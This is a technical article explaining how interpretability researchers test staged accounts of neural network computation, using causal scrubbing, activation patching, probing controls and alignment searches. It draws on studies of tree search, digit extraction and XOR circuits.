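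2. Working backwards from the output, replace each activation that the hypothesis mentions with the one from another random sequence that agrees on the relevant quantity. The key at position 2 may come from any sequence with A at position 1. The value at position 2 may come from a different sequence, as long as it has B at position 2.
3. Apply the same rule to whatever those activations depend on, back to the input.
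4. Replace everything that the hypothesis calls irrelevant with activations from random sequences.
5. Compute the network's prediction and its loss on the reference sequence's next symbol, then repeat with many reference sequences and average.

A single prediction can combine activations from many inputs. When Redwood Research tested hypotheses about a small Transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, the test of the most detailed hypothesis used activations from up to 51 inputs in one run.

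The replacements come from real inputs because a later layer may depend on a signal having its usual size and spread, even if the signal carries no useful information about the sequence.

The score is the share of the network's performance that survives:

recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model loss)

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 0.5, the scrubbed model 0.9, and a baseline that uses no information about the right answer 2.5. The score is (2.5 − 0.9) / (2.5 − 0.5) = 80%. Like a faithfulness score, it depends on the baseline. If the baseline loss were 1.5, the score would be 60%. For the parentheses task, Redwood Research used the loss after randomly shuffling the correct labels as the baseline.

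An 80% score doesn't mean that the hypothesis explains four fifths of the mechanism. One of the method's developers later admitted to being "pretty confused" about how to interpret the numbers. Scores tend to fall as hypotheses become more specific, because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements. In the parentheses example, a general claim about three heads scored 88% with added detail about two of the heads, 84% with added detail about the third, and 72% with both. The hypothesis that the network somehow computes its prediction from the whole sequence permits no replacements and would score 100%. So it makes sense to compare scores only between similarly detailed hypotheses.

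Causal scrubbing is easier to apply to symbols than to numbers because it requires exact matches. Many sequences have A at position 1, but two sequences of noisy real numbers will almost never contain exactly the same pair, so there would be nothing to swap. Redwood Research has experimented with a version that allows approximate matches but reports unresolved conceptual problems with it. Even with symbols, a condition may be so specific that only one sequence in the data meets it.

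The method also tests only whether the network groups inputs as the hypothesis predicts. If a vector holds the multiplier w under one hypothesis and 1/w under another, both hypotheses put the same sequences in the same groups, so they permit the same swaps and get the same score. Gao and colleagues still think some variant of causal scrubbing will be necessary for full confidence in a circuit.

### What a two-stage claim predicts

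The claim that early layers store pairs and later layers fit a rule to them makes three kinds of prediction:

- Removing the stored pairs should disable the fit.
- Altering a stored pair should change the prediction by an amount the algorithm can calculate.
- Changing anything the algorithm ignores should leave the prediction as it was.

The researcher removes the pairs by replacing what the first layer has copied with its average over many sequences. If multipliers in the training data average zero, the best guess without any pairs is 0, so the error should rise to about that of always answering 0. A much smaller rise would mean that the network has another source for the same information or doesn't need the pairs. A much larger rise would suggest that the replacement has damaged something else. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the effect with that of removing random components of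 the same size, since removing almost any large part of a network does some harm.

A rescue experiment can show whether the harm came from the missing pairs. The researcher leaves the first layer's copies removed but inserts the original pairs just before the second layer. If the missing pairs caused the harm, the prediction for 8, 4, 2 should return to 1. If it doesn't, the later layers were also using something else from the first layer.

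**Altering a pair.** Replacing 8→4 with 8→16 should change the prediction from 1 to 3.4. If the prediction stays at 1, the later layers may not read the pair from that position, or they may use only the latest pair. If it moves to 2.5, they do read the pair, but the network may be averaging ratios instead of using least squares. That result would support the claim about storage but count against the claim about fitting. An erratic prediction is harder to interpret, because the edited vector may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

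The effect should also pass through the fitting stage. To check this, the researcher records that stage's output in the run with the altered pair and inserts it into an unaltered run on 8, 4, 2. The prediction should again be 3.4, even though this run stores the original pairs. Geiger and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention, because the inserted value comes from a run that already contained a swap. If altering the pair changes the prediction but inserting the recorded output does not, the pair affects the prediction by a route that bypasses the supposed fitting stage.

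Another test changes the stored pairs in ways that should not affect the prediction. Least squares uses the pairs only through two sums, 8·4 + 4·2 = 40 and 8² + 4² = 80. Replacing 8→4 with −8→−4 changes neither sum, so the prediction should remain 1. A network that averages past targets would probably give a lower prediction, because one target has changed from 4 to −4. Swapping the positions of two earlier pairs should also have no effect, since least squares ignores their order. If the prediction does change, the network uses information that the hypothesis leaves out. For example, it might give more weight to recent pairs, in which case the proposed fitting rule would need revising but the idea of stored pairs could remain.

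Gao and colleagues found a failure of this kind by changing the input itself. Their list circuit averages over the whole context, so they predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a Python list would affect how the network closed the list, even though it shouldn't. With a suitable comment, they got the network to close a flat list with two brackets instead of one.

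## What happened when staged accounts were tested?

Interventions have largely supported one detailed staged account and overturned another. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a network that finds paths through trees. They proposed that it starts at the goal and climbs about one level per layer, and their tests supported most of this account. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained networks to extract single digits from numbers written in different bases. The formula for the answer suggests a series of stages, and linear probes recovered the result of each one. But interventions showed that the output did not depend on those results where the probes had found them.

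### Finding a path from the far end

Brinkmann and colleagues generated random binary trees, in which each node has at most two children. A prompt lists the tree's edges, each as a parent followed by a child, and then gives the goal (always a node without children) and the root. The network has to output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. For example, a small tree might have the edges

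Q→G, P→Q, P→T, R→P, R→S

with G as the goal and R as the root. The path is R, P, Q, G, so the first prediction should be P.

The edges R→P and R→S don't show which child leads to G. A search from the root may have to follow both branches, but a search from the goal never has to choose, because every node has only one parent. Going up from G gives Q, then P, then R. The network has to do all of this in one forward pass, since P is its first output.

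The trees in the experiment had 16 nodes. The network had six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. It trained on 150,000 trees with their edges in shuffled order, then produced the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The researchers count more than 10¹⁹ possible trees, so the network can't have memorized them.

### One level per layer

The proposed algorithm begins with token binding. For each edge, the first layer copies the parent into the child's position, so the position of G in Q→G holds both nodes. This layer also copies the goal into the final position, where the network makes its prediction.

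From the second layer on, the heads at the final position act as what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. A deduction head attends to the edge whose child matches the node reached so far and copies that edge's parent, like an induction head in reverse. In the example, the second layer matches Q→G and copies Q, the third matches P→Q and copies P, and the fourth copies R. The first layer is used to bind each edge's parent and child together, so a network with L layers can climb L − 1 levels, which is five for this six-layer network.

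Probe results support the binding step. The researchers scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect probe. At the positions of the children, the F1 score for the full edge rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. At the positions of the parents it reached only 0.19, because the causal mask prevents those positions from attending to the child that comes next. The weights are consistent with these results, since the first head matches each child's position to the one just before it, and the second head's keys depend on what the first has copied. The researchers couldn't analyse the weights of later layers in the same way, because the MLPs in between made the calculation intractable.

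For those layers, the main evidence comes from causal scrubbing. The hypothesis was that the head in layer ℓ writes the node that is ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. In the example, the third-layer head should write P, so replacing its output with its output from a different tree in which P is also two edges above the goal should change nothing. On paths of up to five edges, such swaps preserved close to 100% of the network's performance, on a scale where assigning equal probability to every token scores zero.

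On longer paths, the hypothesis still described most of what the heads in the first four layers did, but it failed for the last two layers. After swaps in those two layers, the network confidently predicted wrong nodes, so the heads there must be doing something besides climbing.

### When the goal is more than five levels down

One of the trees that Brinkmann and colleagues show has its goal, node 11, nine edges below the root, node 9. The path upwards is

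11, 10, 12, 6, 0, 15, 13, 5, 1, 9

and the root's two children are 1 and 7. The right first step is 1, but climbing five levels from 11 only reaches 15.

The researchers found that the network also climbs from other nodes, at other positions, and joins the resulting paths. It does this at "register tokens", positions whose own content is no longer needed, such as commas or parents that the first layer has already copied elsewhere. If one of them held the path from 15 up to 1, the final position could copy it and complete the search. The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so the causal mask prevents the network from using the goal to choose where these climbs start. Each register token tends to start from a particular node. Position 36, for instance, mostly started from node 6, unless node 6 had no children or had not yet appeared.

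A probe recovered the expected partial paths from the register tokens after the fourth layer, with an F1 score of about 0.93. To test whether the network uses these paths, the researchers replaced the activations at those positions with activations from other trees. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but a significant effect on longer ones. The pattern roughly matches what one would expect if the network relies on the register tokens once the main climb runs out of layers. The patched network could still favour the right node on some long paths, so it does not depend only on the partial paths.

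Another resource is a shortcut in the last two layers. The heads there attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child. In the small tree, with R as the current node, the heads attend to P→Q, P→T and Q→G:

| Node | Raised | Lowered | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
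| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| G | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If these contributions are equally large, P wins without any search because it is a child of R that has children of its own. In the nine-edge tree, nodes 1 and 7 each have one child, so the shortcut can't distinguish between them. The evidence for the shortcut comes from weights and probes, not from a test that disabled it.

The published analysis also covers only prompts that list the edges from the bottom of the tree up, even though the network trained on shuffled lists. Brinkmann and colleagues report that other orders seem to produce similar mechanisms with different register tokens, but they call these observations preliminary.

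Transformers can search faster than by climbing one level per layer. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes small networks without a causal mask that search a graph from every node at once. Each node's position stores the set of nodes it can reach, and each layer merges these sets. If every position covers two steps, one merge can extend the range to four and the next to eight. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a theoretical construction in which each layer after the second doubles how far the network can look ahead. The number of layers alone therefore doesn't determine how far a network can search. Joining partial paths at register tokens is already a step towards the faster method.

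### A formula with stages built in

In the tree study, the researchers worked out an algorithm by examining the network. Darade and Thorat had an obvious candidate before they trained one. Their networks receive a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from zero on the right, and must return the digit of N at that position when N is written in base B:

answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. For N = 123, B = 10 and D = 1, dividing N by B^D gives 12.3, which rounds down to 12, and dividing 12 by 10 leaves a remainder of 2. In base 8, 123 is written 173, so the digit at D = 1 is 7.

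The researchers trained three ten-layer networks with different random starting weights and different held-out examples. The number N ranged from 0 to 999 and the base B from 2 to 30. The test used combinations of N and B that had not appeared in training, although each number and each base had appeared separately. Average accuracy was 99.83%.

They then looked for the steps of the formula with linear probes, which they scored by R², the share of a quantity's variation that a probe predicts. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. At the position of the digit that specifies D, the probes recovered the power with an R² of 1.00 after the first layer and the quotient with an R² of 0.96 after the third. The answer was easiest to read at the output, after the last layer, with an R² of 0.94. A linear formula applied directly to N, B and D reached only 0.25 for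 the power and 0.50 for the quotient, so both quantities were easier to read linearly from the network's activations than from N, B and D.

One would expect this pattern if the network computed the power first, then the quotient, and then sent the quotient to the output.

### What an untrained network already contains

A probe may succeed because training has taught the network to compute a quantity, or because the quantity is easy to extract from almost any mixture of the inputs. To tell these explanations apart, Darade and Thorat rebuilt each network with its original random weights and probed it again. Some quantities were nearly as easy to read from the untrained networks as from the trained ones.

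The researchers summarised the difference as the share of the remaining gap that training closed:

gain = (trained R² − untrained R²) / (1 − untrained R²)

The gain is the share of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score that training closes, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.96 would be a gain of 60%. For the power, the gain was 98% after the first layer, and for the answer it was 89.1% after the last. For the quotient at the position of D, the average gain peaked at 32.8%, after the seventh layer. At that gain, a trained score of 0.96 implies an untrained score of about 0.94 or higher, so most of the apparent evidence for a quotient stage was present before training.

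Random weights can do this because an untrained attention layer mixes the digits of N, B and D, and untrained MLPs then combine them in many random nonlinear ways. Each position in these networks holds 384 numbers, and a weighted sum of that many random features can approximate complicated functions. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) noted that the layers of an untrained image classifier provided useful features.

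The probes' test was also fairly easy. The probing examples contained only ten bases, and the researchers shuffled the examples before splitting them into fitting and scoring sets, so nearly every combination of base and position in the scoring set would also have appeared in the fitting set. Because the power depends only on B and D, a probe could score well by separating a few dozen known cases, without any general method for computing powers.

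*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing interpretability methods in general on randomized networks for comparison. The title refers to a brain-imaging study whose standard analysis appeared to show a dead salmon's brain responding to photographs of people. In the paper's example, a simple probe on a language model with random weights could predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive. The comparison rules out different explanations depending on which part of the network the researcher randomizes. For instance, resetting one block tests whether that block's training matters.

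Brinkmann and colleagues compared their edge probes with probes on the activations before the first layer. This comparison controls for information in the token vectors, but not for information that an untrained attention layer would mix in. The objection is less serious here because the weights show the first head attending to the right position.

The power scored well above the untrained baseline, but the next experiments showed that the output doesn't get the power from the position of D either.

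### Changing what the output reads

Darade and Thorat began with ablation. They stopped the output positions from attending to the digit of D in some layers and left all other attention intact.

| Layers in which the output could not read D | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First | 99.8% |
| First two | 73.1% |
| First three | 55.9% |
| Last six | 99.8% |
| Last eight | 91.0% |
| Last nine | 35.1% |
| All ten | 32.1% |

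The second layer matters most. Accuracy falls from 91.0% to 35.1% when it is removed along with the last eight layers. Without access to D, the network still has N and B, and 32.1% is about what would be expected if it guessed which of three or four positions the prompt had asked for.

The second layer uses the first layer's output at the position of D. Darade and Thorat argue that this early dependence is hard to reconcile with a network that mainly uses the quotient, which the probes recovered best after the third layer. This is weak evidence by itself, because the probes could already recover the quotient quite well before then.

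The researchers used patching to find out what the output reads from D's position. They ran the network on a source prompt, but whenever an output position attended to the digit of D, they replaced that digit's keys and values with those from a donor prompt. The output still read N and B from the source. When they did this only in the second layer, with donors that differed in D, the network gave the donor's answer in 67.6% of cases and the source's in 25.1%. The share of donor answers ranged from 43% to 81% across the three networks.

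They then patched all ten layers, using three donors for each source. One donor differed only in N, one only in B and one only in D, and each had a different answer from the source. For the source N = 123, B = 10, D = 1, we could choose donors with N = 456, B = 8 or D = 2. What the network should answer depends on what the output reads from the position of D:

| Quantity the output reads there | Donor N = 456 | Donor B = 8 | Donor D = 2 |
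|---|---|---|---|
| D alone | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Power | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Quotient | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Finished answer | 5 | 7 | 1 |

The quotient for N = 456 is 45.6, which rounds down to 45 and leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 10. If the output positions use the quotient, the answer should change from 2 to 5. The donor with B = 8 supplies a quotient of about 15.4, which rounds down to 15. The output still has the source's base of 10, so the answer should again be 5, which differs from both the source's answer and the donor's.

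The experiment matched the first row. When the donor differed in N, every answer stayed the same as the source's, and the same was true when it differed in B. When the donor differed in D, the network gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time and never the source's. The donors with a different N rule out the quotient as the quantity that determines the answer along this route. The donors with a different B also rule out the power. (When D is 0, the power is 1 in every base, so those cases can't contribute to the second conclusion.)

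Without the near-total transfer of D, the other two results could be explained by the patch missing whatever the output depends on, or by the network storing a backup copy of the quotient elsewhere. A backup would also have preserved the source's answer when D changed, but that answer was not preserved.

### Where N, B and D come together

The quotient might still reach the output by another route. For example, the model could combine N and B at some other position and then pass the result to the output. To look for such routes, Darade and Thorat ran a greedy, ACDC-style circuit search over the attention connections.

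The resulting circuits kept about 20% of the candidate connections, counting each layer separately, and answered 93.40% of the test examples correctly. In these circuits, the digits of N, the digits of B and the digit of D reach the output by mostly separate routes. The only other important link runs from the position that predicts the first digit of the answer to the one that predicts the second. The three networks shared 17 of the 18 routes found in any of them. When the researchers varied the search thresholds, a connection between the N and B parts of the prompt appeared in only 3 of 27 searches.

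The circuit alone reproduces most of the network's performance, but the researchers do not claim that it is unique or the smallest possible. Its accuracy is about six percentage points lower than the full network's, so it leaves out something the full network uses. The search tests connections one at a time, so it could miss a route if another can substitute for it.

Darade and Thorat reject only the claim that the network calculates the quotient at the position of D and sends it on. They tested what one route carries, but did not work out how the output positions turn N, B and D into a digit. The network could still compute the power and the quotient at those positions, after the three inputs have arrived.

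The training data may explain why the networks did not learn to use a quotient calculated at D's position. They trained on prompts with the three fields in all six possible orders, and D comes after both N and B in only two of them. In the other four, the causal mask prevents the networks from calculating the quotient at D. The output comes last in every order, so combining the inputs there always works. A network trained only on the order used in the tests might well have learned to use the quotient at D. A smaller, five-layer network showed the same selectivity for D, but it had also trained on all six orders.

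### Why unused quantities can be easy to read

A quantity is decodable if a probe can recover it from an activation, and used if changing it there would change the output. The quotient was decodable at D's position, but the model did not use it in forming the answer along the route from D to the output. Darade and Thorat suggest one reason why training might still improve the decoding. A Transformer applies the same weights at every position. If training shapes those weights to combine N, B and D at the output, they will partly combine them at D's position too, whether or not later computation uses the result. Darade and Thorat did not test this explanation.

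Similarly, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks to close nested brackets of different types. In ( [ {, the curly bracket must be closed first because it was opened last. Probes could recover the nesting depth at each position (3 after the curly bracket here) and the distance between brackets in the nested structure. Removing the directions that encoded depth had almost no effect on accuracy, nor did removing the main directions for distance. But when the researchers stopped the second layer from attending to the bracket that needed closing, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random connection.

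Depth and distance are still relevant, however. In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues changed the second layer's queries and keys and found that the same directions help determine where the layer attends. The network can evidently do without these directions in the residual stream, but they still take part in the computation. Whether a quantity counts as used therefore depends on which component the researcher assumes is reading it.

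Probes can also miss positions that affect a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes could barely recover the count from the image patches containing the objects, but patching those positions changed the answer. Those positions probably don't need to contain the total, since later attention can add up what they contribute. In the last layers, probes easily decoded the count from the same positions, but patching them had no effect. A researcher who relied on probes would have wrongly chosen the last layers over the middle ones.

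### Two results of "no change"

The tree and digit accounts each name a quantity, a location and a reader, which makes the two tests easy to compare.

| | Tree search | Base digits |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Node a set number of edges above the goal | Quotient N / B^D |
| Location | Final position | Position of D |
| Reader | Next layer's head | Output positions |
| Swap | Same node, taken from another tree | Quotient from a different N or B |
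| Predicted effect | None | Usually a different answer |
| Observed effect | Almost none, up to five edges | None |

In both studies, the decisive swaps barely changed the predictions. This supports the tree account, which predicted no change, and contradicts the quotient account.

An unchanged prediction is stronger evidence against an account than for one, because swapping an activation that the network doesn't use also leaves the output unchanged. Darade and Thorat could rule out an unused activation for their route, since changing D along it changed almost every answer. Brinkmann and colleagues have less direct evidence. Their patches to the register tokens had no effect on short paths, which suggests that the network solves those at the final position. The bound edges and attention patterns are also consistent with a climb from the goal. But the scrubbing score for a single head would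 also be near 100% if that head did nothing on short paths.

Replacing the third-layer head's output with one that represents a different node would settle this. In the small tree, that head should write P, and the fourth-layer head should then look up the parent of P and copy R. If a researcher replaced the third-layer head's output with one that represents T, the fourth-layer head should instead look up the parent of T and copy P. If it still copied R, the fourth layer would not be reading the third layer's output, even if the scrubbing test had gone well.

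## Can a wrong account pass the tests?

In the tree-search network, a head that did nothing on short paths would still have passed the scrubbing test. A wrong account can also pass when the activation under test does affect the output, because several algorithms may fit the same results, or the swap may produce the expected answer by a route the network doesn't normally use. Correct accounts can fail too, for example when other components make up for the stage a researcher removes.

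### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They used multilayer perceptrons small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. In their main example, the network learned exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 but not both. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

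The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. The researchers ran every possible circuit by itself, and 85 of them got every answer right. They then looked for consistent ways to interpret the neurons in these 85 circuits as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

A single neuron can have several interpretations because a researcher has to decide which activations count as "off" and which as "on". Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if only 0 counts as "off", and an AND gate if 0 and 1 both do. The rest of the circuit rules out some choices. For example, if the circuit computes XOR and the only other hidden neuron is interpreted as an AND gate, this one can't be AND too, because both neurons would be "off" for inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1), which have different XOR values. More combinations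 of interpretations remain possible in circuits with more neurons.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to find where the network might implement them. Both algorithms had placements that reached 100% accuracy, 159 in total. When the researchers trained networks with more neurons per hidden layer, going from two to five, the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700 and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

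Some of these explanations may differ only by a spare connection, so the totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. The task is also unusually simple, with only four combinations of inputs (plus a little noise). Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that fewer explanations fit richer behaviour, though not necessarily only one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

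Méloux and colleagues question whether choosing the smallest circuit is a good solution, since it could mean dismissing a completely different explanation over one extra node. They also point out that someone who only wants to predict or control the network may not need a unique explanation. Uniqueness matters more for a claim about stages, because if two placements of the same algorithm pass every test, the tests support the algorithm but can't show which component stores the pair 8→4 or which one reads it.

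### When the alignment does the computing

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the search can use any reversible function to map activations to the algorithm's variables, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
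- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that a layer's activations identify the whole input. Suppose a vector holds only the numbers 8, 4 and 2. A sufficiently flexible map can calculate the multiplier ½ from them, even if the network never does. A researcher then swaps in the multiplier 3 from the sequence 1, 3, 9, so the prediction should become 2 × 3 = 6. By the third assumption, some setting of the activations leads to 6, and the map can return that setting. The swap therefore succeeds even though only the map carries out the proposed algorithm.

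Sutter and colleagues tested this on the task with two pairs of shapes, with number vectors in place of the shapes. With linear maps, the two-variable algorithm fitted the early layers of a trained network better than the third layer. With nonlinear maps, it fitted all three layers almost perfectly, which removed the apparent evidence about where the algorithm was located. The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

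The result was more extreme for Pythia, a family of language models, on indirect object identification (IOI). In this task the model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, and it should name Mary as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models couldn't do the task, so the result doesn't depend on the fifth assumption.

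Some argue for restricting the map because a rotation can't perform such a calculation. In the 410-million-parameter model, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability and approached 100% only after full training. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% throughout training.

But networks may encode some variables nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss them. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even these maps may learn part of the answer. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect a linear encoding. Otherwise, they know of no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be.

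The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that a search will find it or that it will work on new inputs. A map trained on one set of names scored poorly when tested on another. An algorithm that copies the first input also stayed near 50% on the shapes task with every kind of map, apparently because even the nonlinear map was too small.

### Swaps through an unused pathway

A linear map can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how with a network that has three hidden units and returns its input unchanged. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into a run on 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally:

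| Hidden unit | Input 1 | Input 5 | After the patch | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the input. But in a normal run only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant because it is always 0, though it could affect the output. The patch takes the difference between the first unit's values in the two runs and writes half of it into the second unit.

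Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes the order of the names. They looked first in the eighth layer's MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% means the preference disappears on average, and a larger reduction means it reverses.

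| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP didn't help, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half the preference. Most of that effect depended on the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. These weights compress 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected from the output, which leaves plenty of room for directions like this one. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as faithful to the model's computation.

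In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion". They argue that a good direction can fail the test for a disconnected part. In the three-unit network, the third unit's direction also has a disconnected part. When they remove it and patch along what remains, the output rises from 1 only to 1.8, even though this unit carries the signal.

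That calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length one. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the shortfall larger, but under the standard patching formula it brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the rescaled test doesn't distinguish the two in this small network. Both groups accept that the toy example is ambiguous, because rotating its hidden units can swap the roles of the two directions. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real Transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

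Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is small. They consider a 4.2% flip rate a failure to find anything, and note that their own work routinely produces much higher scores, including about 85% on a reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded measure because several components may share a signal, and three components that each removed half the preference would together reverse the answer.

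A researcher who looked only at the graded score could easily have taken this MLP for part of the circuit, though Wu and colleagues are right that nobody should accept an alignment that flips 4.2% of answers. The toy network also shows that even a perfect score wouldn't establish that a component is part of the circuit. Either pathway can be used to control the output, but a claim about a stage concerns the pathway the network normally uses, so it needs further evidence, such as the effect of patching the whole component.

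### Activations the network never produces

After the patch in the toy network, the second unit's value is 2, although it is 0 for every ordinary input. Makelov and colleagues found that their MLP patch in GPT-2 also moved activations outside their normal distribution. As with ablation, later layers may respond unpredictably to such values, so it is useful to compare patched activations with ordinary ones.

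Even exactly replacing a stored pair, such as 8→4 with 8→16, can create this problem, because no noiseless sequence with a single multiplier contains both 8→16 and 4→2. This conflict helps distinguish the candidate algorithms, but it may also be new to the network.

One solution is to start with a smaller change. If the first pair becomes 8→4.4, least squares predicts 1.08 and averaging the ratios predicts 1.05. If the network was trained on noisy sequences, its training data will have included many pairs that disagree by this much. The predictions are closer together, so the researcher needs more precise measurements, but a failure is easier to interpret.

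### Later components that compensate

The backup heads described earlier can make an important stage look unimportant. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found such backups in large language models.

Suppose a stage adds 1 to the score for the correct answer. When a researcher removes it, a later head adds an extra 0.7. The score falls by only 0.3, so the stage seems to contribute much less than it does. To measure its direct contribution, the researcher can remove the stage while holding the later head at its activation from the original run. The score then falls by the full 1.

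The 0.3 is what the network loses if it can adapt, and the 1 is what the stage contributes in an ordinary run. Swaps don't avoid the problem entirely, because a backup may also respond when a patch changes a feature's value, as Makelov and colleagues note.

### Signals that matter only in combination

Suppose three signals are each 0 or 1, and the correct answer is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If random values replace all three, the network is right half the time. Restoring one or two signals doesn't help, because any signal that is still random makes the answer random. Restoring all three makes every answer correct, but a search that restores only one or two at a time would miss all of them.

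When the test starts from the intact network instead, randomising any one signal reduces accuracy to 50%. The test therefore detects all three signals, but it doesn't show that they work only in combination.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, used this example to examine scores that assign one number to each pair of signals. They proved that some of these scores are zero for every pair. Others are plus or minus ¼, so they spread a three-way effect over pairs that have no effect of their own.

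Their alternative measures how much each signal helps when combined with every possible subset of the other signals. It compares the smallest gain, the largest gain and the gain when the signal is alone. A signal is redundant if it helps alone but not alongside another, and has synergy if it helps more alongside others than alone. This would identify the two interchangeable connections that single ablations miss.

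The number of combinations to test doubles with each additional signal. Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit, and they report that the method separated redundant backup heads from heads that work in combination. For larger sets, the method has to sample contexts and may miss the one in which a signal is redundant.

### Networks with a known answer

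Researchers can check a method by trying it on a network whose algorithm they already know. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a Transformer. The program determines which component computes each variable, so a researcher can compare a proposed circuit with the true one. But the weights are much tidier than training usually produces, so a method may find these circuits more easily than learned ones.

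InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) trains Transformers to respond to interchange interventions as a chosen algorithm would, and penalises any effect from components outside the intended circuit. The resulting networks have a known circuit, and their weights look more like those of an ordinary network. But because the training uses interchange interventions, these networks may be unusually favourable to methods that rely on them.

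MIB, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), compares methods for finding circuits and, separately, methods for locating an algorithm's variables. Gradient-based attribution and learned masks were best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search was best at locating variables, while features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many rarely active parts, were no better than ordinary neurons. Most of the models in MIB are real language models whose true circuits nobody knows. For these models, MIB scores a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour, so a high score doesn't prove that a method has found the right circuit.

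The same caution applies to comparisons with circuits that people found by hand. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a GPT-2 task about comparing years, it kept 68 of roughly 32,000 connections, and all 68 were in a circuit that researchers had already found. The agreement is impressive, but the earlier circuit could have been incomplete.

### New inputs, new seeds and margins of error

Held-out inputs should differ from the training inputs in a way that matters to the claim. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with new names. For a network that continues numerical sequences, a researcher could find the alignment using some multipliers and test it on others. An untrained network is as useful a control for alignments as for probes.

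Repeating the search on one network with different random seeds shows whether the method finds the same circuit each time. Training several networks from different seeds shows whether they learn the same algorithm, and the networks trained on 94 Markov chains did not. Neither kind of agreement proves that a circuit is the only valid one, since a search may consistently find the same circuit even when many are valid.

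Statistical guarantees account for chance in the choice of tests. The margins of error in Asiaee's framework can also account for a researcher comparing many circuits and reporting the best. With 100 circuits, the standard correction assigns each one a hundredth of the total error probability, which widens the simplest margin after 1,000 swaps from 4.3 to about 6.4 percentage points.

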